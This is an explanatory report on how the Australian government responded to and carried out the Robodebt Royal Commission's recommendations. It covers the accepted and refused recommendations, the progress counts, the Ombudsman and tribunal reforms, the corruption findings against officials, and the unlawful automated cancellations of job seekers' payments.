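# The Australian government's response to the Robodebt Royal Commission

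## What the Royal Commission recommended and what the government accepted

Robodebt was an automated scheme that Australia's Liberal-National Coalition government ran from 2015 to 2020 to claim money from current and former welfare recipients. Its method of calculating debts had no basis in law, and many of the people who received a demand owed nothing. A royal commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023 and made 56 recommendations. In November 2023 Anthony Albanese's Labor government, which had replaced the Coalition after the 2022 election, accepted 49 of them in full and the other 7 "in principle".

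### How Robodebt worked

The Department of Human Services, which later became Services Australia, paid welfare benefits through Centrelink. Under Robodebt, a computer system compared the income a person had declared to Centrelink with the income their employers had reported to the tax office for the financial year. If the two figures differed, the person had to explain the difference online. If the person didn't reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system applied income averaging, which divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the entire year. If the average exceeded what a recipient could earn before their benefit was reduced, the system counted an overpayment and raised a debt.

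Suppose a person earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and then lives on benefits for 13 fortnights with no earnings. Their income for the year is $26,000. Averaging spreads this over 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned $1,000 in each, including the 13 in which they truthfully declared nothing. They therefore appear to have undeclared income for half the year and to owe a debt.

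Under the Social Security Act 1991, a benefit depends on what a person earned in each fortnight, so an average alone cannot prove an overpayment. The Commission's overview of the scheme, in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), explains how far Robodebt departed from earlier practice. Centrelink had matched tax data for years, but only to prompt staff to check about 20,000 files a year by hand. Robodebt made recipients disprove figures up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

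Officials had reason to doubt averaging before the proposal went to Cabinet in 2015. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which is responsible for welfare policy and law, warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. An analysis by Human Services in the same year found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff calculated manually, according to a summary of the Commission's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released. The proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way Human Services assessed income would not change.

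In late 2019, in a case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared that averaged tax data could not establish a debt. The government closed the scheme on 30 June 2020. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off a further $1.751 billion in debts. The Coalition had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion, but the Commission put the scheme's net cost at about $565 million.

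### The Commission's report

The Albanese government set up the Commission on 18 August 2022 (Robodebt Royal Commission, *Robodebt Scheme*) and put Catherine Holmes in charge. Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, gave the Governor-General a 990-page report on 7 July 2023 (InDaily, *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report*, 2023). A sealed chapter referred individuals to other bodies for investigation.

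The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) lists its recommendations by chapter, and most respond to a particular failure in the scheme's history. Thirteen concern recipients, their advocates and front-line staff, whose complaints the department had dismissed. Six would change how proposals reach Cabinet, so that ministers learn whether a plan needs new legislation. Another six deal with data-matching, automated decisions and debt recovery.

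Another 13 recommendations concern government lawyers. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told DSS in a draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS paid for the advice but left it in draft and did not act on it, and the scheme ran for more than another year. Holmes therefore recommended that agencies finalise any draft advice within three months or record why they had not.

Five recommendations concern the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which reviewed government decisions. Its members had set aside Robodebt debts because averaging did not prove that people owed the money, but the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and Human Services continued the scheme unchanged. Five more concern the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent office that investigates federal agencies. In 2019 the head of Human Services had persuaded the Ombudsman not to raise the scheme's legality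 in a report. The last eight concern the Australian Public Service (APS), the federal civil service, and range from induction training to penalties for former agency heads.

Holmes did not think recommendations alone could prevent a repeat. She wrote in her preface that whether the public service became robust enough would depend on "the will of the government of the day", because the service's culture comes from the top. She also wanted politicians to stop setting taxpayers against welfare recipients, a habit she found on both sides of politics. The government explicitly agreed with her first point. It also took up the second, but used a Coalition minister's threats as its example and left out her remark about both sides.

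### The response of 13 November 2023

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) addresses the recommendations one at a time. It defines "accepts in principle" as a commitment to a recommendation's objective where the government either has another way of achieving it in mind or thinks the matter needs further consideration. The label does not distinguish between these two rather different commitments.

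| Accepted in principle | What the Commission asked for | What the government offered |
|---|---|---|
| 12.2 | Consider a reference group to report on people's experience of claiming income support | A general vision for services and new design standards; no mention of a group |
| 13.3 | More face-to-face support for vulnerable recipients | The same design standards, and continued changes to service centres |
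| 13.4 | More social workers and better referral to them | An existing strategy for 2021 to 2025, and other ways of reaching social workers |
| 15.2 | Attach legal advice on the need for legislation to proposals that go to ministers | Short summaries of the legal issues |
| 18.2 | Restore the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts | Careful consideration of options, including time limits |
| 21.3 | Have an agency's legal division oversee its replies to investigations that the Ombudsman starts without a complaint | A rule that nobody involved in the matter may lead the reply |
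| 23.1 | An immediate and full review of the structure of the social services portfolio | A promise to be guided by the findings when considering that structure |

The government had a good reason for its response to recommendation 21.3. Some agencies have no legal division, and in others the legal division may be part of what the Ombudsman is investigating. This happened with Robodebt, where a DSS lawyer wrote the thin 2017 advice that the department gave the Ombudsman to defend averaging.

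The government's reasoning on Recommendation 15.2 is weaker. It thought a concise summary would help ministers more than the complete legal advice, which may be true if the summary is honest. But the 2015 proposal misled Cabinet because the officials who wrote it controlled what it said about the law, and officials would also control a summary. Recommendation 15.3, which the government accepted in full, offers some protection because proposals must now state whether the government's own law office has reviewed and agreed with any advice on the need for legislation.

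The government mostly deferred its decision on recommendations 18.2 and 23.1. Green Left's *Labor falls short on Robodebt royal commission measures* (2023) notes that Parliament removed the six-year limit on debt recovery in 2016 with support from both major parties. It also describes the recommendation to restore the limit as "rejected", which goes too far, though the government did not promise to restore it.

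Accepting a recommendation in full could also commit the government to little, because several recommendations asked it only to "consider" or "explore" something. Recommendation 17.1 said the Commonwealth should consider legislation to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, and the government accepted it by undertaking to "consider opportunities for legislative reform". In the introduction to its response, the government stated a firmer commitment to develop such a framework, but it gave no date.

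Some strongly worded recommendations received vague replies. Recommendation 11.3 was that Services Australia remove any feature that lets the warning flag on a vulnerable person's file expire automatically. The government accepted this and described its existing guidance to staff, but did not mention automatic expiry. In other cases the government went further than the recommendation. Holmes asked for a duty on officials to assist the Ombudsman, and the government offered to create the same duty towards the separate taxation ombudsman.

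Ministers announced $22.1 million in new money over four years from 2023-24, and $4.8 million a year after that, in a joint release published by the Department of Social Services, *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission*. The money was for the Ombudsman, a revived council of experts on administrative review, the offices that advise on legal risk, and work on a legal framework for automated decisions. None of it was for social workers or service counters. The ministers pointed instead to $228 million they had already announced for front-line services in 2023-24.

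The Community and Public Sector Union (CPSU), which represents Centrelink staff, welcomed the response but was mainly worried about funding. Its national secretary, Melissa Donnelly, said that each accepted recommendation needed resources behind it and that "as it stands, this is not the case". She singled out face-to-face support and social workers. The union has an interest in more jobs for its members, but her complaint on those two points fits the response, which set no target for either.

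Cassandra Goldie of the Australian Council of Social Service, the peak body for community services, also welcomed the response, and told The Canberra Times that automated decisions were still cutting people off from help. The Antipoverty Centre, an advocacy group, wanted Centrelink to stop collecting debts altogether, arguing that there is no humane way to take money from people who cannot afford the basics. Bajkowski (2023), in *Big name, no consequences*, complained that the ministers' announcement included no names or punishments. The response did not address the sealed chapter, and investigations of 16 current and former public servants were still under way.

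### The refused change to Cabinet secrecy

Holmes closed her report by calling for the repeal of section 34 of the Freedom of Information Act 1982. The Act lets members of the public request government documents, and section 34 exempts Cabinet documents as a class. O'Donovan (2023) writes in *Commissioner Holmes' Revolution* that the exemption covers Cabinet submissions and their drafts, Cabinet's own records and ministers' briefings on those submissions, whatever the public interest in their contents. Holmes also wanted the Cabinet Handbook to state that the label "Cabinet document" does not justify secrecy. A government would have to give an identifiable public interest reason for withholding a document or part of it.

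Services Australia had relied on section 34 to withhold the February 2015 minute in which officials first put the plan to ministers. That minute recorded DSS's advice that the plan would need new legislation. Justin Warren, an IT expert, had spent six and a half years trying to obtain the business case and was still in court in September 2023. The Canberra Times' *A functioning FOI system could have stopped robodebt in its tracks* recounts Holmes's argument that if the papers had been released when people first asked for them, the public would have known about the legal advice and that Cabinet had not heard of it.

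The government refused to repeal section 34. It argued that Cabinet needs frank advice from ministers and senior officials, and that ministers who must defend a decision together in public have to be free to disagree in private. Holmes had anticipated the argument about frank advice. She had read the ministerial briefs and Cabinet papers on Robodebt and found no frank advice in them that the threat of disclosure might have inhibited. O'Donovan calls Robodebt a control experiment because the officials wrote under the full protection of section 34 and still did not give ministers a candid warning. One scheme cannot show that secrecy never encourages candour, and Holmes's finding is less relevant to arguments between ministers. But the government restated the general principle without engaging with her evidence. Repeal would also have left other exemptions in place, including those for national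 security and international relations.

The official count is 56 because of this refusal. The Robodebt Royal Commission said it had made "57 recommendations", the last of which was to repeal section 34. The government counted "56 recommendations and one closing observation", which allowed it to say that it had accepted every recommendation in some form. The New Daily's *Public servants investigated over robodebt findings* (2023) reported that Mark Dreyfus, then attorney-general, called the item a "closing comment" and ruled out amending the Act.

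The government's reading has some merit. Unlike the others, the item has no number, and the Attorney-General's Department had already filed it under "Closing observations" in its summary on the morning of the report's release. But Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, had told parliament in July that there were 57 recommendations. Green Left quotes one unnamed Labor staffer, second-hand from *The Saturday Paper*, as saying "We wanted a clean 56, a good news story." The journalist Rick Morton also criticised the count in the podcast episode *The ‘missing’ robo-debt recommendation* (2023), whose description accuses the government of pretending that the last recommendation does not exist. That accusation is a little unfair, since the response devoted a page to the item and openly rejected it.

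Two years later the government proposed changing the Act in the opposite direction. Maria O'Sullivan, a law academic at Deakin University, said in The Point's *New research on proposed FOI laws show it would block access* (2025) that the changes would widen the Cabinet exemption further.

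## Changes inside the public service and how progress was counted

A year after its response, the Australian Government published its *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024), with a table listing each of the 56 recommendations, a summary of the government's response and a status. It counted 28 as implemented and 28 as ongoing. "Implemented" meant that the government judged its own response to be complete, even if that response offered less than Holmes had asked for.

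| Subject | Recommendations | Implemented by November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients, advocates and front-line staff | 13 | 5 |
| Proposals to Cabinet | 6 | 5 |
| Data-matching, automation and debt recovery | 6 | 1 |
| Government lawyers | 13 | 7 |
| The appeals tribunal | 5 | 2 |
| The Ombudsman | 5 | 3 |
| The public service as a whole | 8 | 5 |

The government had made the most progress on proposals to Cabinet, where it could rewrite its own procedures. It had done the least on data-matching, automation and debt recovery, the subjects closest to what Robodebt did. The only completed item in that group was to obtain legal advice on whether Services Australia and the tax office were exchanging data lawfully, and the advice was that they were.

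### Legal advice and records

Four recommendations concern what ministers learn about the law before they approve a budget proposal, and the government marked all four implemented. Under the first (15.1), a proposal must state whether it needs new legislation to be lawful, or say that officials have not been able to work this out. Whether the spending needs legislation is a separate question. A proposal must also state whether the government's own law office agrees with any legal advice (15.3), and make clear what advice officials obtained, on which risks, and from whom (15.4).

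The remaining item, 15.2, shows how much the status depends on the government's response. Holmes wanted the full legal advice, but the government chose summaries, changed its procedures to require them, and marked the recommendation implemented. That was correct by the government's own measure, and a careful reader can see the difference because the table prints both the recommendation and the response. But the total of 28 includes an item on which the government decided against what the Commission had recommended.

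Two further recommendations deal with the savings that officials claim for a crackdown on welfare payments. Holmes wanted Services Australia and DSS to document the assumptions behind these estimates (15.5) and give that documentation to the Department of Finance for testing (15.6). The government marked 15.6 as implemented but 15.5 as ongoing. It seems doubtful that the agencies could reliably provide the documentation while they were still arranging to produce it.

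The rules on draft legal advice respond to the Clayton Utz episode. Holmes wanted her three-month limit to apply to both DSS (19.5) and Services Australia (19.6). DSS's chief lawyer told staff to finalise outside advice "as soon as is practicable" and not to leave it in draft indefinitely. Services Australia told its lawyers to put a note on the file if they could not practicably finalise an advice. In May 2023, the Attorney-General's Department had already warned the heads of all government legal teams that they could not disregard advice because it was a draft, or leave it unfinished because it was inconvenient.

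These instructions forbid what DSS did in 2018. But the government's summaries do not mention the three-month limit for either agency, and without a deadline an official can always say it is not yet practicable to finalise the advice. The government still marked the DSS item as implemented but left the Services Australia item as ongoing, although its summary describes a more complete rule for Services Australia.

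Holmes also wanted the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees standards and conduct in the APS, to write standards for documenting important decisions and discussions, and to train staff in them (23.8). The government offered a publicity campaign on why records matter, based on existing National Archives guidance, and an online training module for new staff. It did not promise new standards, so it could eventually mark the recommendation as implemented even if none were written. The item was still ongoing in November 2024.

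### Services Australia's 26 recommendations

Services Australia leads work on 26 of the 56 recommendations, including most of those that a welfare recipient might notice. Holmes asked it for a comprehensive debt recovery policy (18.1) that followed the consumer regulators' guideline for debt collectors and took account of each person's circumstances. She also asked that staff hold off recovery while a person disputed a debt, where the law allowed.

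The agency introduced a new debt management program in 2024–25 and says it will review the program every year. It had stopped using private debt collectors in April 2023, before Holmes reported. People can now pause their own repayments during a disaster or crisis. Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, described these changes in the Australian Government's *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*, but did not mention any pause for people disputing a debt.

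According to the annual report of Services Australia (2025), the agency raised about 1.73 million social security debts in 2022–23 and 1.4 million in 2024–25, a fall of 19 per cent. Their total value fell only from $2.5 billion to $2.4 billion, so the average debt rose from roughly $1,450 to $1,700. Private collectors brought in only 1.9 per cent of the money recovered in 2022–23, so ending their role affected a small part of the system, though it may have spared some people distress.

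The advocates' channel (12.1), a more tangible change, lets community lawyers contact a trained staff member directly about clients who are in crisis or otherwise vulnerable. The agency tried it for six months with Economic Justice Australia, a peak body for welfare-rights lawyers, and then made it permanent. By the time of the annual report, 19 legal services and 121 registered users had joined, and staff had resolved more than 1,700 enquiries since July 2024. Holmes had suggested something broader, such as a national line for advocacy groups, but asked the government only to consider the options.

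The record on vulnerable recipients is less clear. Under recommendation 11.3, warning flags would not expire automatically, and staff would speak to the recipient before removing one. The November table listed the recommendation as ongoing. Shorten counted it as implemented in his release but did not say whether flags still expired.

Shorten also reported 130 additional permanent social workers. Services Australia (2025) reported in a July 2025 briefing for its minister that it had recruited more than 160 during 2024 and had 665 in total, in 214 locations. The briefing gives no earlier total, so the net increase cannot be calculated from it. The agency went further than the government had promised by beginning a trial of a "Lived Experience Reference Group", which resembles the customer group that Holmes had suggested (12.2) and that the response had passed over.

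The agency also set up ways for front-line staff to report problems, including surveys, round tables and a register of systemic issues. In response to recommendation 23.6, senior executives now spend time in front-line work. A third of them had taken part by late 2024, about six months after the program began, and the government had already marked the recommendation as implemented.

Shorten's release, which appeared within weeks of the November table, said that Services Australia had implemented 25 of its 26 recommendations. The table had marked only 10 of them implemented. Shorten's 25 included 11 that were still awaiting final assurance, an independent check on whether the work was complete, so those 11 were not implemented in the ordinary sense of the word. A few weeks of work might explain the difference between the other 14 and the table's 10, but the release still put the larger figure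 of 25 first.

Later figures support this. At 30 June 2025 Services Australia counted 21 recommendations as fully implemented, four fewer than about half a year earlier, with 2 partially implemented and 3 still in external assurance. Three of the four were still awaiting assurance and the fourth, recommendation 20.1, had moved from implemented to partially implemented, but the agency had not undone any finished work.

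That fourth item matters because the old tribunal's rulings against Robodebt debts had not stopped the scheme. Holmes wanted a system to alert senior officials to tribunal cases that raised important legal or policy questions. In July 2025 the agency told its minister that it was still assessing systems for screening cases from the new Administrative Review Tribunal. The tribunal had opened in October 2024, before Shorten counted the recommendation as implemented.

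The other partial item, 16.2, concerns the governance of data-matching with the tax office. The Australian National Audit Office, which examines federal agencies for parliament, made eight recommendations in its privacy audit, *Managing the privacy of client information in Services Australia*, five of them to Services Australia. According to IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*, the auditors found that the agency had not fully implemented the Royal Commission's data-matching recommendations and had published only 13 of the 32 protocols that describe its data-matching programs.

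The auditors also found that Services Australia had stopped matching data under a 1990 Act and was following voluntary guidelines instead, with "no documented rationale or legal advice" for the change. Robodebt had begun in a similar way, when officials changed how they used tax data without settling the legal question. The audit finding does not mean that the matching under the guidelines was unlawful or produced false debts.

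### Action against individual officials

The government addressed accountability for Robodebt through a change in the law and through investigations. Only the change in the law was among the 56 recommendations. Holmes asked for the Public Service Act 1999 to be amended to make clear that the Australian Public Service Commissioner could investigate former agency heads (23.7). She also wanted the Act to allow disciplinary declarations against former agency heads and employees, since an agency cannot demote or dismiss someone who has already left.

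The government agreed to both and added a power Holmes had not requested. The commissioner can now start an inquiry into a possible breach of the APS Code of Conduct without waiting for a referral, which was previously required. In the Australian Government's *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*, which accompanied the November table, ministers said the Act now ensured that former agency heads could be held to account. The table marks the item as implemented.

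The investigations came from Holmes's referrals, most of which were in the sealed chapter of her report. These investigations do not count towards the 28 implemented items, and the government could accept all 56 recommendations without committing itself to any penalty.

The Public Service Commission finished its inquiries into 16 current and former officials before the November 2024 update and found that 12 of them had breached the Code of Conduct. As SBS reported, the commission named only two of the 12: Kathryn Campbell, who had led the Department of Human Services, and Renée Leon, who succeeded her.

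Holmes had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal watchdog that began work in July 2023. They were Campbell, Mark Withnell, Serena Wilson, two other senior officials and Scott Morrison, the former prime minister, who had been social services minister when the scheme began. The watchdog began its investigation on 4 April 2025, 21 months after the referral, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Investigators heard from more than 40 witnesses. In March 2026 the watchdog found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not.

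The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that in 2015 Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, led two DSS officials to believe that the new online system would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that averaging would be central to it. The anti-corruption commission was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead Cabinet's budget committee. It thought colleagues might by then have persuaded him that the plan needed no legislation.

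Wilson was a deputy secretary at DSS when the Ombudsman investigated Robodebt in 2017. She left the department's 2014 legal advice out of its first reply to the Ombudsman. In a second reply, she said that Human Services had adjusted its use of averaging, that DSS had therefore dropped its view that the plan needed legislation, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The watchdog found that she knew all three claims were misleading.

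The watchdog did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. It said it would have done so if there had been enough admissible evidence, but the law bars criminal courts from using what the two had told its investigators. Withnell had told them that he wrote the changes that made it look as if averaging had been removed from the proposal, and that he had always known it was still there. Wilson had accepted that she probably left out the legal advice. A court could hear their evidence to the Royal Commission, but the watchdog thought this alone would leave reasonable doubt.

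The government released the sealed chapter in March 2026, after the investigations had ended. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026) reports that Holmes had recommended inquiries by the federal police, a legal body, heads of departments, the Public Service Commission and the anti-corruption watchdog. Michelle Rowland, the attorney-general, told parliament that all of them were complete. Felicity de Somerville, who lost $11,500 when Centrelink took money from her bank account in 2017 despite an agreed payment plan, said she was not surprised that nobody would "get in trouble". Her remark is too sweeping, given the 12 breaches of the Code and the two public findings of corruption, but the watchdog's investigation ended without a referral for prosecution.

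The watchdog made no recommendations of its own. It said the government had since implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on the budget process and on dealing with the Ombudsman, and that these should be enough to prevent a repeat. Its finding on Withnell gives some reason to doubt this. The new Cabinet rules require officials to disclose what legal advice they have, but lawyers can only assess the scheme that officials describe to them. If an official wrongly tells them a plan no longer involves averaging, they may in good faith approve a plan that differs from the real one. The rules do at least make it easier to find out afterwards who gave the advice and what it covered.

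### After the November 2024 count

When ministers released the November table, they promised another update in early 2025. The government does not appear to have published one, or any later table covering all 56 recommendations. The ministers also said they were on track to implement "the majority" by the end of 2024, which required only one more than the 28 already marked as implemented.

Services Australia's figures for June 2025 cover only its own 26 recommendations. For the other 30, outsiders have to piece together progress from individual announcements and laws, such as the Oversight Legislation Amendment Act 2025, which strengthened the Ombudsman's powers. In July 2025, the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS) complained in *Key Robodebt RC recommendations still not implemented two years on* that the government had still not implemented every recommendation and that "alarming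 flaws" remained in the welfare system. Services Australia's figures also show that some of its own recommendations had not been implemented.

When the anti-corruption findings came out, ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek repeated in *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report* that the government had accepted all 56 recommendations in full or in principle, but they gave no new count of how many it had implemented. Katy Gallagher, the minister for the public service, said only that the government had "acted on the Royal Commission findings across the Service".

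There is little independent evidence on whether officials now behave differently. The Susan McKinnon Foundation (2024) worked with Richard Mulgan, an emeritus professor, to draw ten lessons for the APS from Robodebt, and argued that the service must build them into its daily work. But they drew those lessons from transcripts of the Royal Commission's hearings, which took place before the government responded.

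## New powers for the Ombudsman and a new review tribunal

Two bodies outside the welfare agencies examined Robodebt while it was running, and neither stopped it. In 2017 the Ombudsman began an own motion investigation (one begun without a complaint or referral). Brookes, in *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat*, recounts Holmes's finding that officials stalled and "withheld key documents that fell within the scope of the requests", including advice that doubted the scheme's legal basis. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT) recognised the legal problem, but their rulings were unpublished and did not change the scheme.

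Holmes partly blamed the agencies for the failed investigation. According to iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill*, she also found "deficiencies" in the Ombudsman's own processes. The office depended on agencies to search their files and hand over what they found. Unlike the Auditor-General, it could not directly access their computer systems.

### The duty to assist and access to records

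The *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025* took effect on 15 February 2025 and carries out recommendations 21.1 and 21.2. Agency heads must now ensure that their agencies use their "best endeavours" to assist the Ombudsman, and each officer must personally use their best endeavours to assist too. Holmes had asked for a duty to assist investigations, but Dreyfus (2024) said when introducing the bill that the new duty would cover everything the Ombudsman does, including preliminary inquiries and later checks on whether an agency has followed a recommendation.

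The Act also allows investigators to inspect and copy relevant records at an agency's premises or remotely. For remote access, they must give written notice of when they will inspect the records, and can then use a login or an agency laptop. The power also covers contractors that deliver services for an agency. However, the attorney-general can issue a certificate that keeps particular documents from the Ombudsman, and an agency can decline to help with remote access if it would pose an unacceptable security risk. Equivalent rules apply to the Taxation Ombudsman, as the government had promised.

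Failing to provide reasonable help with access is an offence, with a maximum fine of 10 penalty units, or $3,300 when the Act began. The wider duty to use best endeavours has no criminal penalty, but the Australian Public Service Commission (APSC) warns in *Enhanced oversight of the APS* that an employee who breaches this duty may breach the APS Code of Conduct and face sanctions. The APSC expects staff to hand over everything that could reasonably be relevant, even if the Ombudsman did not specifically ask for it. In 2017, DSS left its 2014 legal advice out of the material it gave the Ombudsman.

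Direct access is probably the more valuable reform. A duty of good faith does little to stop an official who is determined to hide a document, because no one can punish the omission until someone discovers it. An investigator who can search the agency's system has a better chance of finding the document. But searches take skilled staff, and the Ombudsman will receive only an extra $2.3 million over four years and $700,000 a year after that, which iTnews reported was for the office's complaints team.

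The bill met little resistance in parliament. A Senate committee examined it over the summer and recommended one minor administrative change, which the government accepted. The Greens proposed an amendment that would have left the new powers unchanged. In it, they noted "community outrage" at the lack of accountability and called on the government to release the sealed chapter and abolish punitive welfare compliance measures. The amendment failed, but the government released the chapter a year later. The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee received the government's formal reply on 2 September 2025, more than six months after the bill became law.

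The government declined to have an agency's lawyers oversee its replies to own motion investigations (21.3), and instead barred anyone involved in the matter from leading the reply. This deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, but the agency still decides who counts as involved, and the person leading the reply may not know enough law to notice that important legal advice is missing.

### The new tribunal and the revived council

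The Administrative Review Tribunal (ART) replaced the AAT on 14 October 2024. In response to recommendation 20.4, it must publish decisions that reach a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy or administration. The rulings against Robodebt mattered largely because the same error affected thousands of debts, but a single ruling about a $1,500 debt may not look significant. The requirement that members report systemic problems they notice in their cases is therefore also important. The tribunal's president can pass these reports to ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council (ARC).

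The ARC is an expert body that advises on the whole system for reviewing government decisions. It dates from 1975, and the Coalition government discontinued it after almost 40 years. Holmes recommended reinstating it (20.5) and having it educate officials about administrative law (23.4). *Appointments to re-establish the Administrative Review Council* (Dreyfus, 2024) named Margaret Allars, a barrister and law professor, as chair and three other members, all for five years from 12 December 2024. The ART president, the Ombudsman and the Information Commissioner are also members. One of the appointed members, Graeme Innes, had resigned by February 2026.

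The tribunal has used the new reporting channel at least once. A letter about the Department of Social Services' *Freedom of Information Request 53844* refers to a "Notice of Systemic Issue No. 1 of 2024", to which both the social services minister and the department's secretary replied. The Administrative Review Council decided not to inquire into the notice, but to write a statement of position on the broader issue, which its *Meeting of ARC 18 July 2025* (2025) describes as how agencies implement the decisions of courts and tribunals.

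That issue closely resembles what went wrong with Robodebt, so it is encouraging that the tribunal raised it within months of opening. The council has been slower. It decided in May 2025 to write the statement and was consulting on a draft by November. According to the Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 30 March 2026* (2026), members were still discussing how to finalise it. A warning system that takes well over a year to produce general guidance would have done little for people receiving Robodebt demands in 2017.

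The council has published a revised guide to writing statements of reasons. In March 2025, Dreyfus requested the council's largest piece of work on welfare, an inquiry into how the ART reviews social security decisions. The report was due by 30 June 2026, but the Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026) shows that members were still discussing what they needed to do to finish it. Until the report is published, it is hard to judge how well the tribunal serves welfare recipients.

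Some submissions to the inquiry suggest the worst delays come before a case reaches the tribunal. A person who disputes a Centrelink decision first asks Services Australia for an internal review, and can then seek a first and a second review in the tribunal. Basic Rights Queensland, a community legal service, said its clients waited between six months and two years for the internal review alone. National Legal Aid (2025) said some reviews took years, and proposed a limit of 90 days. Both organisations see mainly people with difficult cases, so their clients' waits may be longer than most. Even so, these delays matter because the tribunal cannot report a systemic problem until cases reach it, and Robodebt lasted only about five years.

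### A test case: penalties for job seekers

On 4 February 2025, 11 days before the new Act took effect, the Ombudsman announced an investigation into another partly automated welfare system. The new access powers applied to investigations already under way, so this one is an early test of the reforms.

The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises job seekers who miss appointments, do not apply for enough jobs or fail to meet other obligations. For most people, a contracted employment service provider sets these obligations and records a demerit when a person misses one without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia interviews the person. If it finds them capable of meeting their obligations, they enter a "penalty zone", where a first failure without a reasonable excuse costs one week's payment and a second costs two. After a third, the payment is cancelled,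 and the person must reapply and go without income support for four weeks.

Until April 2022, the law required the government to apply these penalties. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in each case, but nobody changed the computer system or the instructions to staff. When an official recorded that a job seeker had no reasonable excuse, the system still cancelled the payment automatically. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations, which affected 964 people by July 2024, were unlawful.

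The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR), which is responsible for the framework, had prepared the change itself and thought the new wording would only reflect existing practice. Its policy staff assumed the lawyers knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the amendment's implications. Services Australia noticed the change from "must" to "may" and told DEWR it was "critically important" to discuss the bill, but seems to have dropped the matter once DEWR assured it that nothing would change in practice.

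DEWR then partly repeated the history of Robodebt. In September 2023, two months after Holmes reported, outside lawyers told DEWR that the cancellations might be unlawful. It received draft advice in March 2024 but did not pause the cancellations until 4 July. The Ombudsman thought the draft gave DEWR enough reason to act, and that by waiting the department had put the risk on job seekers. Still, DEWR paused the cancellations two months before the advice was final, whereas DSS had left the Clayton Utz draft unfinished and let Robodebt continue.

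DEWR did not brief the Ombudsman's office about the problem until 27 November 2024, almost five months after the pause. The duty to assist did not yet exist, but it might not have made a difference, because the Act requires officials to help the Ombudsman do his work and does not expressly require them to report their own agency's mistakes.

The investigation went much better than the one in 2017. The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, quoted emails between the two agencies, established when DEWR received legal advice, and concluded that both agencies had acted contrary to law. It is hard to know how much the Act contributed, since DEWR had disclosed the problem before the Act passed. No power of access could have produced reliable data on the outcomes of complaints about providers, because DEWR had not stored the information in a usable form. DEWR also told investigators that it had an app for detecting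 misuse of the framework by providers, but later admitted that the app was unfinished.

### Compensation and the role of providers

In December 2025 the Ombudsman published a second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). It found that First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those whose payments had been unlawfully cancelled, compared with about 16 per cent of those using the employment service. By 1 December, 604 people had received $872,964, an average of roughly $1,450 each.

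The Ombudsman did not think DEWR's approach to compensation was fair or reasonable. The department compensated only those whose payments it would not have cancelled if officials had used their discretion properly. Others could send in more information, and anyone with further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money, had to make a separate claim. Some would need records from three years earlier to correct an error that was entirely the government's. Although a person who would have lost the payment anyway is arguably no worse off, officials had never considered these people's circumstances at the time, and the department was now trying to reconstruct what they would have decided.

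The Ombudsman also questioned the decisions that put people at risk of cancellation. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia overturned 27 per cent of the 18,170 failures that providers had reported for people in the penalty zone. In the three months to September 2024, it found that 51 per cent of the job seekers it assessed could not meet the obligations in their plans. About 60 per cent of the people found unable to meet them had disclosed new information, so providers were not necessarily careless in every case. But the Ombudsman thought that providers kept poor records and that DEWR did too little to hold them to account. In the two years to July 2024, the department put one provider on a performance improvement plan and issued 11 warning notices, while providers suspended job seekers' payments about 1.37 million times in 2023–24 alone.

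The new tribunal can do little about these earlier steps. Job seekers cannot appeal against a demerit, or against the finding that they can meet their obligations, because the law does not treat that assessment as a formal decision. They can appeal against the eventual cancellation, but Services Australia's standard letter explained this right in small print and gave no detailed reasons, so it was hard to know whether an appeal was worth trying.

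### What the agencies did with the recommendations

The Ombudsman can recommend changes but cannot compel an agency to make them. DEWR accepted all seven recommendations in the first report, and Services Australia accepted the five that applied to it. DEWR later accepted the recommendations addressed to it in the second report. *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026) set out the department's progress in August 2026, and DEWR updated parts of it in October.

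| Recommendation | Position in late October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep cancellations for repeated failures paused until they comply with the law | Still paused; DEWR expects to resume them in early 2027 |
| Issue the Digital Protections Framework that parliament required in 2022 | A draft, on which public consultation has closed |
| Set out who checks automated systems when the law changes | The two agencies have a joint protocol |
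| Train staff every year in making lawful decisions | Annual training is mandatory for DEWR staff |
| Make compensation fairer and easier to obtain | DEWR is inviting likely claimants to apply, in batches, including for non-financial losses |

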